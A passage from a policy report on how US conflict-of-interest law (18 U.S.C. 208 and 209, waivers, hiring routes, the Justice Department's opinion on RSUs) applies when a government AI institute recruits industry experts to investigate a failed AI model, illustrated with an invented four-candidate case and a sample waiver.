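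Later work also found conditions in which disclosure helps. A student advising a stranger about a jar of coins has little reputation to lose and cannot refuse the conflict. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when the people being advised could penalise the adviser. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who had a choice often avoided conflicts they would have to disclose. In a 2019 study by Sah, disclosure reduced bias where the professional norm was to put the client first.

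Even expert readers may make little use of a disclosure. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues showed authors' conflicts of interest to only some of a medical journal's peer reviewers. The two groups gave manuscripts almost the same ratings across about 3,000 reviews.

None of these experiments involved a government emergency, but they suggest that disclosure is most useful to someone who can act on it. An official who learns about the secondee's RSUs can keep her out of the decision on withdrawal, but a minister who hears the $1,000,000 figure alongside her opinion has no good way to tell how much to discount that opinion. If the minister needs to hear from her anyway, institute staff should explain her ties, and she should leave before the minister decides.

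### The four candidates' answers

In the invented case, A and B both went public two years ago, and their lock-ups have ended. None of the four candidates has a family interest to report or a legal dispute with a developer, but their other answers differ.

| Question (invented answers) | Secondee from A | Alumna of A | Employee of rival B | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shares | 4,000 unvested RSUs in A, $1,000,000 | 2,000 vested shares in A, $500,000 | Shares in B, $800,000 | None |
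| 2. Pay and benefits | Health insurance from A | None | Full salary from B | None from a developer |
| 3. Right to return | Yes, to the same job | No | Still employed by B | No |
| 4. Job talks | None | None | None | A has offered a part-time post |
| 6. Grants and computing | None | None | None | $200,000 grant and free computing from A |
| 7. Work on the failing part | Helped to plan the suspect training run | Worked on earlier versions | None | None |
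| 9. Promises of silence | To A | To A | To B | A may read papers from the grant before publication |

The alumna's next step depends on question 1. She can sell her shares within a day, unless she knows something confidential that bars her from selling, and would then have no financial tie to A. If A had listed as recently as Anthropic and on the same terms, she could have sold about $50,000 worth on the first day but would have had to keep the other $450,000. She cannot help much if she is afraid to talk, so the official should also settle what her promise of silence covers.

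The academic's job offer is more urgent than the grant, because A is a possible employer until the academic declines the offer, which takes one email. The grant would still be a conflict of interest, so the academic could then run tests that other people can repeat but should not advise on whether to withdraw the model.

B competes with A and would benefit from seeing how A trains its models. The institute therefore has to decide what B's employee may see before deciding what work to offer them.

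The secondee's answer to question 7 matters more than her million dollars in restricted stock units. She cannot sell the stock units, and even if she gave them up, she would still have planned part of the training run. She should therefore not judge what caused the failure, but she can tell the investigators where the logs are and what A changed. The institute should interview her as a witness that same day, before she reads any evidence.

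## Hiring industry experts in an emergency under United States law

Once an institute has chosen from the four candidates, it needs a legal way to bring them in. In the United States, the route it uses determines who may pay them, how long they may stay and which criminal conflict-of-interest laws apply to them. The two most important of these laws for surge experts are section 208 of title 18, which bans government employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and section 209, which bans outside pay for government work.

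### The ban on outside pay

Under section 209, a federal employee commits a crime if she accepts a salary, or any addition to it, from anyone other than the government as compensation for her government work. Whoever pays her also commits a crime. Each faces up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offence was wilful. Prosecutors do not have to show that the payer got anything in return.

The hard part is deciding what a payment is for. If Developer A paid the secondee her normal salary during a year at the institute, the money would look like payment for that year's work, while dividends on shares she already owned would not. RSUs fall in between, because A promised them before she left but they vest while she works for the government. If her 4,000 RSUs vested in twelve equal quarterly instalments, she would receive 1,333 shares in A over the year, worth about $333,000, which is well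 above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

The U.S. Code lists several exceptions to section 209. For example, employees may stay in a former employer's pension or health plan. More important in an emergency, the ban does not apply to people who serve without government pay or to special government employees, whom an agency appoints to serve no more than 130 days in a 365-day period. A could therefore pay the secondee's full salary during her three weeks at the institute without breaking section 209, provided that the institute had appointed her as a special government employee.

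This solves only the problem of pay. Special government employees remain subject to most of the criminal ethics laws, including section 208, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (GAO's *DOGE* (2026)). The secondee could lawfully draw her salary from A and still commit a crime by investigating A's model.

### Eight routes compared

The speeds in this table are rough judgements. They leave out security clearance, which could delay any of these routes.

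| Route | Likely speed | Who pays | Time limit | Sections 208 and 209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employee (a status that goes with another route) | As fast as the other route | Government, the home company or nobody | 130 days in 365 | 208 applies; 209 does not |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Days | Government or nobody | One year, or none for strictly intermittent work | 208 applies; 209 applies unless the expert is unpaid or a special government employee |
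| Ordinary temporary appointment | Days for a critical need, otherwise weeks or months | Government | 30 days plus 30 more for a critical need, otherwise usually one year, renewable once | 208 applies; 209 applies except to special government employees |
| Tech Force leave of absence | Months | Government, while the home company's RSUs keep vesting | Usually two years | Both apply |
| Defense Department talent exchange | Weeks or months | Home company | Three months to two years, renewable up to four | Both apply, but the programme's own statute requires the company to keep paying |
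| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Weeks | Agency, home institution or both | Two years, plus up to two more | Both apply, but the home institution may keep paying |
| Contractor | Days under an existing contract, otherwise weeks or months | Government pays the contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Neither, unless the contractor is in effect an employee |
| Emergency volunteer | Hours | Nobody in government | The length of the emergency | 208 applies if the volunteer counts as an employee; 209 does not |

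For a short emergency, the expert appointment will often work best. An agency needs authority from Congress to use it, but the annual funding acts have usually given that authority to the Commerce Department, which houses the US AI institute. Under section 3109 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the agency can then skip the usual open competition. It normally cannot pay more than the daily equivalent of the top General Schedule rate, a little over $600. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets experts who work strictly intermittently serve without a time limit.

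An agency usually has to advertise a job and compare applicants before making an ordinary temporary appointment. Personnel rules have long allowed a faster appointment for a critical hiring need. It can last 30 days and be extended once by another 30. Those 60 days would cover most of the immediate response to an AI incident, though perhaps not the final report.

Volunteers could start soonest, but the law restricts them most. Section 1342 of title 31 of the U.S. Code bars officials from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. The exception does not cover ongoing, regular functions unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property. If A's model were opening hospital networks to attackers, an engineer could probably help that night without pay. She would have a much weaker case for still working unpaid two months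 later to write up the lessons. An agency that wants unpaid help for longer should appoint her as an unpaid expert, because the regulations distinguish such appointments from volunteering.

The Defense Department's exchange was designed for secondees, but it suits this emergency badly. The Department of Defense's *Information Paper* (2025) explains that both the company and the employee must agree to an assignment, so A could refuse. The employee must work for a Defense organisation, and the US AI institute is not one. Under title 10 of the U.S. Code, she keeps her company pay and counts as a Defense employee for the purposes of section 208. The same statute also bars her from access to trade secrets and other non-public information of commercial value to her home company, and almost everything the government learned about A's failure would have such value.

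The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is more useful for hiring academics. Congress passed it so that federal agencies could exchange staff with state and local governments, tribal governments and universities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* also covers "other eligible organizations", which must show that they are non-profits. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required them to submit an Internal Revenue Service statement of their non-profit status and evidence that they mainly provide research, advice or similar services to governments or universities. A and B could not meet that test. OpenAI has a non-profit foundation, but its engineers work for the for-profit company.

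An agency could borrow the hypothetical academic from a university under the Act, and an evaluator such as METR might qualify to lend staff if an agency certified it. The agency can provide all, part or none of the funding for an assignment, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. An archived government page, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, gives the limit as two years, with an extension of up to two more. These terms would not affect A's research grant to the academic.

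An agency needs to keep records that show which rules applied, whichever hiring route it takes. The GAO tried to work this out afterwards for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting effort that brought many outsiders into government. It identified 206 people with posts in the Executive Office of the President, including 27 special government employees. Nine agencies gave information on 64 of them, of whom 49 had completed ethics training and 38 had filed financial disclosures. Some of the others may have done so elsewhere, but ten agencies and the Executive Office did not provide the records needed to check.

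New employees generally have three months to complete their ethics training, so a surge expert could diagnose the fault and leave before taking any. An agency that uses these routes in an emergency should explain the ethics rules to the expert on her first morning.

### The Justice Department's opinion on RSUs

The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists into government, usually for two years. Most would be early-career engineers, but some would be engineering managers on leave from technology companies. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* reported salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. The companies taking part include OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the programme, later added others such as Scale AI.

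A manager on leave for a year or two could not be a special government employee, so section 209 would apply. OPM worried that it would have to ask recruits to give up their RSUs, so it asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for federal agencies, whether they could keep them. On 3 March 2026, the office answered in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) that they generally could.

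The Office based this on a hypothetical employee of a large, listed and diversified technology company. The company awarded him RSUs in December 2024, before anyone discussed government service with him. They vest quarterly over three years as long as he stays employed, regardless of his performance or the company's. In January 2026 he takes unpaid leave and joins an agency that buys from the company. He works on technical projects at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale, and makes no policy. OPM also asked the Office to assume that he would stay out of every matter affecting his home company.

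The payment is illegal only if it is intentionally and directly linked to the government work. The Office uses six questions as guides to whether that link exists. It does not treat the list as exhaustive or any one question as decisive. The last column of this table applies the questions to the invented secondee.

| Question | The Office's imaginary employee | Secondee investigating A (invented) |
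|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the agency and the payer have substantial dealings? | Some, but neither depends heavily on the other | Yes; the institute tests A's models and relies on A for access |
| 2. Can the employee influence the government for the payer? | Hardly, because of his recusal and his job | Yes; her findings could affect whether A has to withdraw its model |
| 3. Does the payer say it is paying for government service? | No, and the company confirms this | A could give the same assurance |
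| 4. Do the circumstances suggest another motive? | Yes, rewarding past work and keeping staff | Yes for her existing RSUs; doubtful for a new award during the crisis |
| 5. Do people outside government get the same payment? | Yes, if they take other kinds of leave | This depends on A's leave policy |
| 6. Does the payment have a basis unrelated to government service? | Yes, a schedule from December 2024 | Yes, if A leaves the schedule alone |

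The Office spent most of its analysis on the last three questions, because a company and an agency can deal with the first three in advance. It accepted that a company might adopt a "civic leave" policy for public service, but looked at whether employees on other kinds of leave received the same benefits. A history of allowing leave only for personal reasons and government work would count against the company, but would not settle the matter. The imaginary company also offers up to 13 months of health insurance during civic leave, and the Office warned that this might break the law if employees who took leave for other jobs did not get it. The company therefore needs to show that it would also have kept insuring the secondee if she had left to work for, say, a start-up.

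The Office decided what the RSUs were for by relying on its 1976 advice about employees on leave as White House Fellows. Under that advice, a company could count the fellowship year towards an employee's seniority, and so towards longer holidays later, but ordinarily could not give him several weeks' paid holiday for that year. The Office thought vesting was more like seniority because the employee had earned the RSUs before he left, although it conceded that this was "a closer question".

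A weakness in the argument that the RSUs are entirely a reward for past work is that the secondee loses them if he resigns. They also pay him to stay attached to the company, including while he works in government. The Office acknowledged this purpose and treated it as a legitimate commercial reason for the payment. That may answer the question under section 209, but it doesn't make him any less dependent on A.

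The Office also advised companies to make any discretionary awards before they start deciding whom to nominate for Tech Force, and declined to say how it would treat an award made shortly after a nomination. A new award during government service could break the law in some circumstances. If A gave the secondee a generous retention award the week its model failed, and then offered her to the government, neither A nor the secondee could rely much on the opinion.

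The opinion did not address RSUs at start-ups, where compensation policies are less settled, or top executives' pay packages. It also did not decide whether the exception for a former employer's benefit plans could cover RSUs. It did treat options that vest only with time the same way as RSUs. It concluded that vesting does not violate section 209 "as a facial matter", so a particular arrangement could still be illegal on its own facts.

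OPM described the typical recruit to the Office as young and relatively inexperienced, with a standard pay package. A week after the opinion, an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the decision would probably be used mainly for the 100 or more managers coming from partner companies (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*). A manager could still have standard RSUs and a technical job, but agencies should check that each one does before relying on the opinion.

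### Why the opinion would not protect the secondee

The secondee meets some of the conditions. A is a listed company, and her RSUs may follow an ordinary vesting schedule. But the Office assumed that she would have nothing to do with A, and the institute wants her because she knows A's systems.

That assumption was central to the reasoning. The Office of Legal Counsel had previously advised that recusal leaves an employee little ability to influence the government for a company, and that uncertainty about the company's other dealings with the agency then matters little. Without recusal, the answers to the first two questions both count against her. The Office also suggested that a company's dealings with an agency could be a problem if the agency is small and the contract is large. The US AI institute is small, and even if it paid A nothing, it would depend on A for access to the model.

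A waiver could make her work on A's model lawful under section 208, but it would not restore the protection. The Office relied on her staying away from A's affairs, and the waiver would be meant to let her take part in them. The institute would need new legal advice on whether her RSUs could vest during a long appointment.

For three weeks' work, the institute can avoid the section 209 question by making her a special government employee, because that section would not apply to her. Full-time work on weekdays would use up the 130 days in 26 weeks. The institute would still need a waiver under section 208, or have to limit her to work that did not count as taking part in the investigation. Instead of hiring her, it could leave her at A and interview her as a witness, as the previous section suggested.

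### Objections to Tech Force

Some doubts about Tech Force went beyond section 209. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that the danger lay in conflicts under section 208, which the opinion mostly assumed would not arise. He doubted that recusal would be easy for someone who advised the government on AI while holding AI shares, and said the Bush White House would have refused such an arrangement. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked whether someone employed by both a company and the government would be more loyal to the company. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a non-profit watchdog, objected that the government had pushed out thousands of its own technologists before borrowing others who might still be beholden to an employer.

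OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had told reporters at the launch that recruits would not have to sell their shares and that his staff had "run down all the various conflict issues". After the opinion, Kupor (2026) argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that almost anyone worth recruiting from the private sector would have deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable. He promised more exchange programmes and called the opinion binding on the executive branch, but it does not bind the courts, and a later administration could withdraw it.

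Kupor told Fortune that the government should take "some modicum of risk" if it could contain that risk, and that OPM would not put former private-sector employees in a position to make purchasing decisions (Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). That limit is sensible for engineers who modernise government software, but it would not help much in an AI incident, where the secondee could affect A's share price through a technical finding without making any purchasing decisions.

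In the summer of 2026 Kupor's own investments became part of the dispute. He had publicly promoted Tech Force's partnership with the trading company Robinhood while he owned Robinhood shares, and on 18 June he sold between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of them. CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate whether he had broken section 208 or other ethics rules (CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026)). An OPM spokesperson had already said that Kupor agreed to every sale and recusal the Office of Government Ethics proposed. The spokesperson said these did not include Robinhood because OPM had no financial relationship with the company (NOTUS's *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He’s Also an Investor* (2026)).

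That answer would not be enough for an AI institute, whose findings could cause a developer's shares to fall even if neither had ever paid the other. The institute has to consider how its findings could affect a company, as well as any contracts between them.

### Moncef Slaoui and the contractor route

A government can also avoid the employee rules by hiring an expert as a contractor. In May 2020, for example, the Trump administration chose Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, as chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Slaoui sat on the board of Moderna, which was developing a vaccine, and held Moderna stock options worth about $12 million and GSK shares worth about $10 million. He left Moderna's board and sold his stake in it, but kept the GSK shares.

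If Slaoui had joined as an employee, section 208 would have barred him from work that affected GSK's finances unless he sold the shares or obtained a waiver. Instead, the Department of Health and Human Services hired him on a $1 consulting contract. As a contractor, he did not have to file the public financial disclosure required of senior officials. When watchdog groups complained, the department's inspector general answered that the employee ethics rules did not apply to Slaoui because he was a contractor.

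Slaoui defended the arrangement in interviews that year, saying that the GSK shares were his retirement savings and that he would not have taken the job if he had to sell them. He promised to donate any increase in their value to medical research. The administration described him as an adviser and said that government officials were responsible for the contracts. Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, replied that he was helping to lead a programme spending billions of dollars on vaccines and should follow the same rules as other leaders. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine from GSK and its partner Sanofi.

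There is no public evidence that his shares influenced his advice. The GSK vaccine fell behind, and the first two vaccines Americans received came from Pfizer and Moderna. That success supports the argument for recruiting someone with his experience, but it does not show that the government had to exempt him from the rules. The government could have made him an employee and considered a waiver, which would have required an official to explain in writing why his financial interest was acceptable.

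The legal line between a contractor and an employee can be unclear. Agencies may not use a contract to hire someone whom officials will supervise much like staff, unless a statute allows it. The American Bar Association's *Section 3109 as Statutory Authority* notes that section 3109 is one such statute, and that it refers both to buying an expert's services by contract and to employing the expert. An agency could therefore use the same authority to bring in the same person under different ethics rules. If she takes instructions from officials every day and does a government job, an ethics office may decide that she is an employee, even if her contract calls her a contractor.

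In the invented case, the institute could hire the engineer from B as a contractor within days if it had a suitable contract with a consulting firm. It should then write the missing rules into the contract, including full disclosure of shares, a list of matters the engineer must avoid and a right to end the work at once. These terms would be weaker than section 208 because an engineer who broke them would risk losing the contract but would not usually commit a crime.

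## Shares and other financial interests under United States law

Employees of the US AI institute, unlike contractors, must comply with section 208, which carries the same penalties as section 209.

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code bars a government employee from taking part "personally and substantially", in her official role, in a particular matter in which she knows that she or certain people close to her have a financial interest. The regulations add that the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. If any of these conditions is not met, section 208 allows her to do the work.

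Prosecutors do not have to prove that the interest influenced the expert. The Supreme Court settled this under an older version of the law in *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961). Adolphe Wenzell, an officer of an investment bank, had advised the government part-time and without pay on the financing of a power plant, while his bank had a good chance of arranging the loans. His superiors knew about the bank, but the law gave them no power to excuse him. The Court allowed the government to refuse to honor the contract without showing that Wenzell had been dishonest or had cost it any money. Congress replaced that law in 1962 with section 208, which allows waivers.

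### What counts as taking part

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) illustrates each condition with examples. In one, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may tell the investigators how many people they can hire, because her part in the case is peripheral. An expert who reads Developer A's logs or suggests a cause for the failure has a much more central part, even if a minister makes every final decision. Taking part in one critical step can be substantial participation, so an engineer who spends ten minutes confirming that a set of logs is complete may have participated substantially.

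Section 208 covers only what a person does as a government employee, so it does not apply to the secondee's answers if she stays at A and responds to the investigators' questions.

A particular matter has to focus on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. In the regulations' example of a military invasion of a US ally, the government's general response is too broad to be a particular matter, but a decision to close a specific oil pipeline in the war zone is one. An AI emergency would involve both general response work and particular matters.

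| Task during the incident (invented) | Particular matter? |
|---|---|
| Finding out why A's model failed | Yes, and A is a party to it |
| Advising on whether A should withdraw the model | Yes, and A is a party to it |
| Drafting a safety rule for all frontier developers | Yes, because they are a small, identifiable class |
| Advising all businesses on how to protect their computers | Probably not |
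| Planning how the government should fund AI research over ten years | Probably not, until it considers particular recipients |

A shareholder in A could therefore work on the last two tasks without selling anything. But the work can change during an emergency. If general advice to businesses turned into advice to stop using A's model, she would have to leave the discussion.

### When a finding affects someone's finances

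An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's decision and the person's gain or loss. It is predictable if there is a real possibility that the decision will affect her finances. The size of the gain or loss does not matter. A finding that A's model is unsafe could lead to its withdrawal, which would reduce A's sales and the value of its shares, so A's shareholders would clearly meet this condition.

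Other financial ties to A may not disqualify an expert. In another of the regulations' examples, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency checks whether his former employer, a large waste company, follows the rules on hazardous waste. He will receive a fixed pension of $500 a month from the company. Section 208 lets him do the work, because nothing suggests that his findings could stop the company from paying. Similarly, a former employee of A with a fixed pension and no shares could investigate the model unless the incident threatened to bankrupt A.

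Shares in A's investors are harder to judge. Amazon, for example, could lose a little value if an investigation found fault with an Anthropic model. An ethics officer might decide that the link between the investigation and Amazon's value was too remote, but could not ignore the link just because the loss would be small. It is safer to treat Amazon as an affected company and check whether the expert's holding is small enough for an exemption.

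The expert breaks the law only if she also knows about the interest. If her husband bought shares in A last year and never told her, she does not break it by working on the case. Once she has asked him in order to answer the nine interview questions, she can no longer say that she did not know.

### Whose interests count

The law treats an employee as sharing the financial interests of her spouse, her minor children, her general business partners, any organisation she serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating or has an arrangement about a future job. The list leaves out parents, adult children and unmarried partners. Interviewers should still ask about their interests, because an expert could easily care more about her adult daughter's shares than about her own.

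A spouse's job does not always create a financial interest. The regulations describe a government lawyer whose wife earns a salary from one of the companies his department is suing. She has no shares or profit-related bonus, and there is no evidence that the case will affect her job or pay, so section 208 does not disqualify him. Engineers at frontier developers usually have equity, so few would be in the wife's position.

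The secondee would have a conflict of interest even if she gave up all her RSUs, because the law counts an employer's financial interests as the employee's own and she still works for A while on leave. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) includes a limited exemption for people on leave from universities, but no equivalent for people on leave from companies. If she resigned and A promised she could return, that promise would be an arrangement about future employment, and A's interests would still count as hers.

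A separate ethics rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers some doubts about impartiality that section 208 does not. It applies when a reasonable person would question whether an employee could be fair, and it specifically covers anyone who worked for the company in the past year. Breaking it is not a crime. The agency can authorise the employee to do the work if the government's need for her outweighs the concern, so this rule is usually easier to satisfy than section 208.

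### Small shareholdings

The regulations exempt some investments that are too small or remote to matter. The limits in this table apply to the combined holdings of the employee, her spouse and their minor children.

| Investment | Largest exempt holding |
|---|---|
| Listed shares in the companies that are parties to the matter, such as A | $15,000 in total |
| Listed shares in other affected companies, such as A's competitors | $25,000 in total, including any shares in the parties |
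| Listed shares affected by an industry-wide rule | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 altogether |
| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | $50,000 in total |
| Diversified mutual funds | No limit |
| Shares in a private company | No exemption |

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes these regulations, raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000 (Federal Register, 2002). If the limit had kept pace with prices since then, it would now be about $27,000. OGE can change these limits by regulation, so an agency should check the current edition before relying on them.

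Suppose an expert owns $12,000 of shares in A and nobody else in her household owns any. She can investigate A's model if A is listed, because her holding is below $15,000, but not if A is private, because the exemption covers only publicly traded securities. A 20% fall in the shares' value would cost her $2,400 in either case, so it is hard to justify the different treatment by how tempted she would be. The rule is arguably backwards, since owners of private shares usually cannot get rid of them quickly.

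Until Anthropic listed in November, an expert who owned any of its shares could not use the exemption. Now an expert can use it while owning up to $15,000 worth. The exemption still does not cover shares in OpenAI, which is private.

The exemption also seems not to cover RSUs. The regulations define a security as common stock, preferred stock, bonds or a few other investments, and do not mention options or promises of shares. So an expert with $12,000 of unvested RSUs in A would probably need a waiver even though A is listed.

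A rise in share price can also push an expert over the $15,000 limit while she is working. An expert who bought $12,000 of Anthropic shares at the offering price would have held about $16,100 worth when trading opened and about $14,000 worth by the end of that day. In an example in the regulations, an employee's stock rises to $17,500 while he is monitoring the company. Once he knows, he has to stop work on the company, get a waiver or sell the excess. The regulations suggest that he leave a standing order with his broker to sell whenever the value passes $15,000. During an investigation, however, an automatic sale could raise questions about trading on inside knowledge.

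### Selling the shares

An employee who owns too many shares can sell them, and section 208 stops applying to those shares once she has. A promise to sell later is not enough. Giving the shares to her husband or minor children does not help either, because their interests count as hers. The law would allow her to give them to her brother, but this would reassure few people about the conflict of interest.

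Selling the shares may bring a large tax bill. If the alumna's 2,000 shares in A cost her $50,000 and are now worth $500,000, she would owe about $107,000 on the $450,000 gain at the top federal rate of 23.8%. Three weeks' work at the usual maximum rate for government experts would pay her a little over $9,000.

Section 1043 of the tax code reduces this problem for regular employees. An employee can postpone the tax if OGE issues her a certificate of divestiture before she sells her shares and she puts the money into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days of the sale. She then owes the tax when she sells those investments. But section 1043 excludes special government employees, so that status, which solves the secondee's pay problem under section 209, would leave the alumna with the full tax bill. She could avoid most of it by keeping her shares and staying out of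 the case.

Some experts cannot sell in time because of a lock-up, a private company's rules or confidential information they hold about A. They have to stay out of matters affecting A until the sale goes through, unless they get a waiver.

### Getting a waiver

Section 208 offers two kinds of individual waiver, with different standards. The speeds in the last row are rough judgements.

| | Section 208(b)(1) | Section 208(b)(3) |
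|---|---|---|
| Who can receive one | Any employee, including a special government employee | Only a special government employee who serves on a federal advisory committee, or whom an agency is considering for one |
| What the official must decide | Her interest is not large enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work | The need for her work outweighs the potential conflict |
| What she must disclose | The matter and the full financial interest | Her finances, in a formal disclosure report |
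| Role of OGE | The agency consults it first where practicable, and sends it a copy | The same |
| Publication | On request, though the agency can remove some information | The same |
| Likely speed | One or two days if her disclosure is complete, but often weeks | Similar for an existing committee; weeks or months if the agency has to create one |

The official responsible for appointing the employee must sign either waiver before the employee starts work on the matter. The agency can consult OGE informally, so a phone call could be enough in an emergency. Section 208 sets no minimum waiting time.

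The (b)(3) waiver would suit an emergency better, because it lets the official consider how badly the government needs the expert. But it is only available to members of advisory committees, which normally need a charter and have to announce their meetings in advance. An expert who joins the institute's own investigation team can only get a (b)(1) waiver. A government that expects to need outside experts could set up a committee before an incident, but that would help only if the work could properly be done as committee advice, which would be difficult for someone who had to read logs with the investigators every day.

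Under the regulations, officials deciding whether to grant a (b)(1) waiver should consider the size of the interest, its share of the person's assets, how much discretion she will have and how sensitive the matter is. They can also consider the need for her services, but the main question is still whether the interest is likely to affect her work.

Comparing an interest with a person's total wealth tends to favour rich people, because a holding that is trivial for a wealthy investor could be most of an engineer's savings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received two (b)(1) waivers in 2025. The White House reasoned that he had sold most of the relevant investments and that the rest were a small part of his wealth. That November, The New York Times reported that he still had hundreds of investments in companies with ties to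 AI, and that his filings did not show what his remaining stakes were worth. Sacks rejected the account. Outsiders cannot check this kind of comparison unless they know the amounts.

An employee who neither sells nor gets a waiver has to recuse herself, which under section 208 means not participating in the matter. She should tell whoever assigns her work that she is recused, but the law usually does not require her to do so in writing.

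### Testing the four candidates

In the invented case, A is a publicly listed company, and the institute wants each candidate to help find out why A's model failed. The table assumes that all four join as employees.

| Candidate (invented) | Interests that count | Result under section 208 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondee from A | $1,000,000 in RSUs; A's interests as her employer | Barred | A waiver, or giving up the RSUs, her job and her right to return |
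| Alumna of A | $500,000 in A's shares | Barred | Selling at least 1,940 of her 2,000 shares, or a waiver |
| Employee of rival B | $800,000 in B's shares; B's interests as their employer | Probably barred | A waiver, or leaving B and selling most of the shares |
| Academic | Possibly the grant; A's interests if they are discussing the job | Barred while discussing the job | Declining the job, if the findings would not affect the grant |

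The secondee is the hardest to clear because an official would struggle to say that a million dollars and her job at the developer were unlikely to affect her work. Even with a waiver, she would be judging a training run she had helped to plan.

The alumna could keep 60 shares, worth exactly $15,000, but any rise in the price would put her over the limit. Selling all her shares would be simpler. Because she left A only eight months ago, the institute should also authorise her work under the impartiality rule.

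B's employee can have a financial interest in an investigation of A, because the withdrawal of A's model could send customers to B. The regulations give a comparable example, in which an adviser reviews a new cancer drug and owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar drug. Approval would reduce that company's sales, so the adviser needs the $25,000 exemption to take part. B's employee has far more than $25,000 in shares, and the exemption would not cover B's own interests in any case.

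The academic's position depends on the details of the grant. In two of the regulations' examples, a researcher's university has a contract with a medical company to help develop a kidney device. The researcher can advise the government on the company's heart device, because there is no evidence that this would affect the contract. Advising on the kidney device would create a conflict, because the university could have to do more testing under the contract to answer her committee's questions. If A's grant paid for research on the failing model, the academic's position would be closer to the kidney device example. If it paid for unrelated work, section 208 would probably allow them to take part once they had declined the job.

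### A waiver for the alumna

The alumna would normally sell her shares. Suppose, though, that a former colleague has told her something confidential about the failure and the institute's lawyers think she cannot lawfully sell yet. Suppose also that her other assets are worth $3.5 million. An official who wanted to grant a waiver might write:

> **Waiver under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(1) (invented)**
>
> The employee owns 2,000 shares in Developer A, worth $500,000, which is 12.5% of her assets. She has disclosed them in full and cannot lawfully sell them at present. A 20% fall in the share price would cost her $100,000, or 2.5% of her assets. For up to 15 working days, she will explain how Developer A designed earlier versions of its model and help institute staff read its training records. She will not choose the tests, write the findings or advise on withdrawal. Two institute engineers will check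 her explanations against the records and note any they cannot confirm. Because of these limits and the size of the holding relative to her assets, I find that her interest is not so substantial as to be likely to affect the integrity of her services. I have consulted the Office of Government Ethics.

This is about the strongest argument for her, and it has serious weaknesses. Her holding is 33 times the exemption limit, and she could lose about eleven times what the government would pay her. The two engineers could check what she told them but might not notice what she left out. If she knew about an old design flaw and steered them towards a different set of records, her explanations could all be accurate and the investigation would still go wrong. The institute wants her because its own staff do not know A's systems, so they are badly placed to catch such an omission.

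The waiver is also hard to justify because the institute does not need to employ her. It could interview her as a witness about the earlier versions, which are most of what the waiver would let her discuss. An interview is less convenient than having her in the office for three weeks, but the official would not have to declare that $500,000 was unlikely to affect her work. The official should refuse the waiver and arrange the interview.

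### Collin Burns and distrust after a sale

If the alumna can sell her shares, she can settle the question under section 208, but people may still distrust her because she used to work for A. A former employer can matter a lot, as it did for Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Trump administration pushed him out as the US institute's director after four days over his ties to Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that officials demanded his resignation and he lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

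*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

It is unconfirmed that Burns gave up Anthropic shares to take the job. Mitchell does not mention any shares, and the reason Financial Express relays is his former job, not his investments. If he did sell or forfeit shares, section 208 would no longer have barred him from Anthropic matters because of them. He could still have needed authorisation under the impartiality rule if he had left the company less than a year before.

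His removal may have had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than with conflicts of interest. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Mitchell notes that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". The US institute still employed Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, that July, and Ian Hogarth chaired its British counterpart despite having once held a stake in Anthropic.

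Before the alumna sells anything, the institute should therefore ask its political leaders whether they would accept someone from A. Otherwise she could owe about $107,000 in tax and lose the job four days later.

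## Limiting what a conflicted expert may do

If the alumna sells her shares in Developer A, section 208 will no longer keep her out of the investigation. But she left A only eight months ago, so the impartiality rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, still applies to her.

### The one-year rule for former employers

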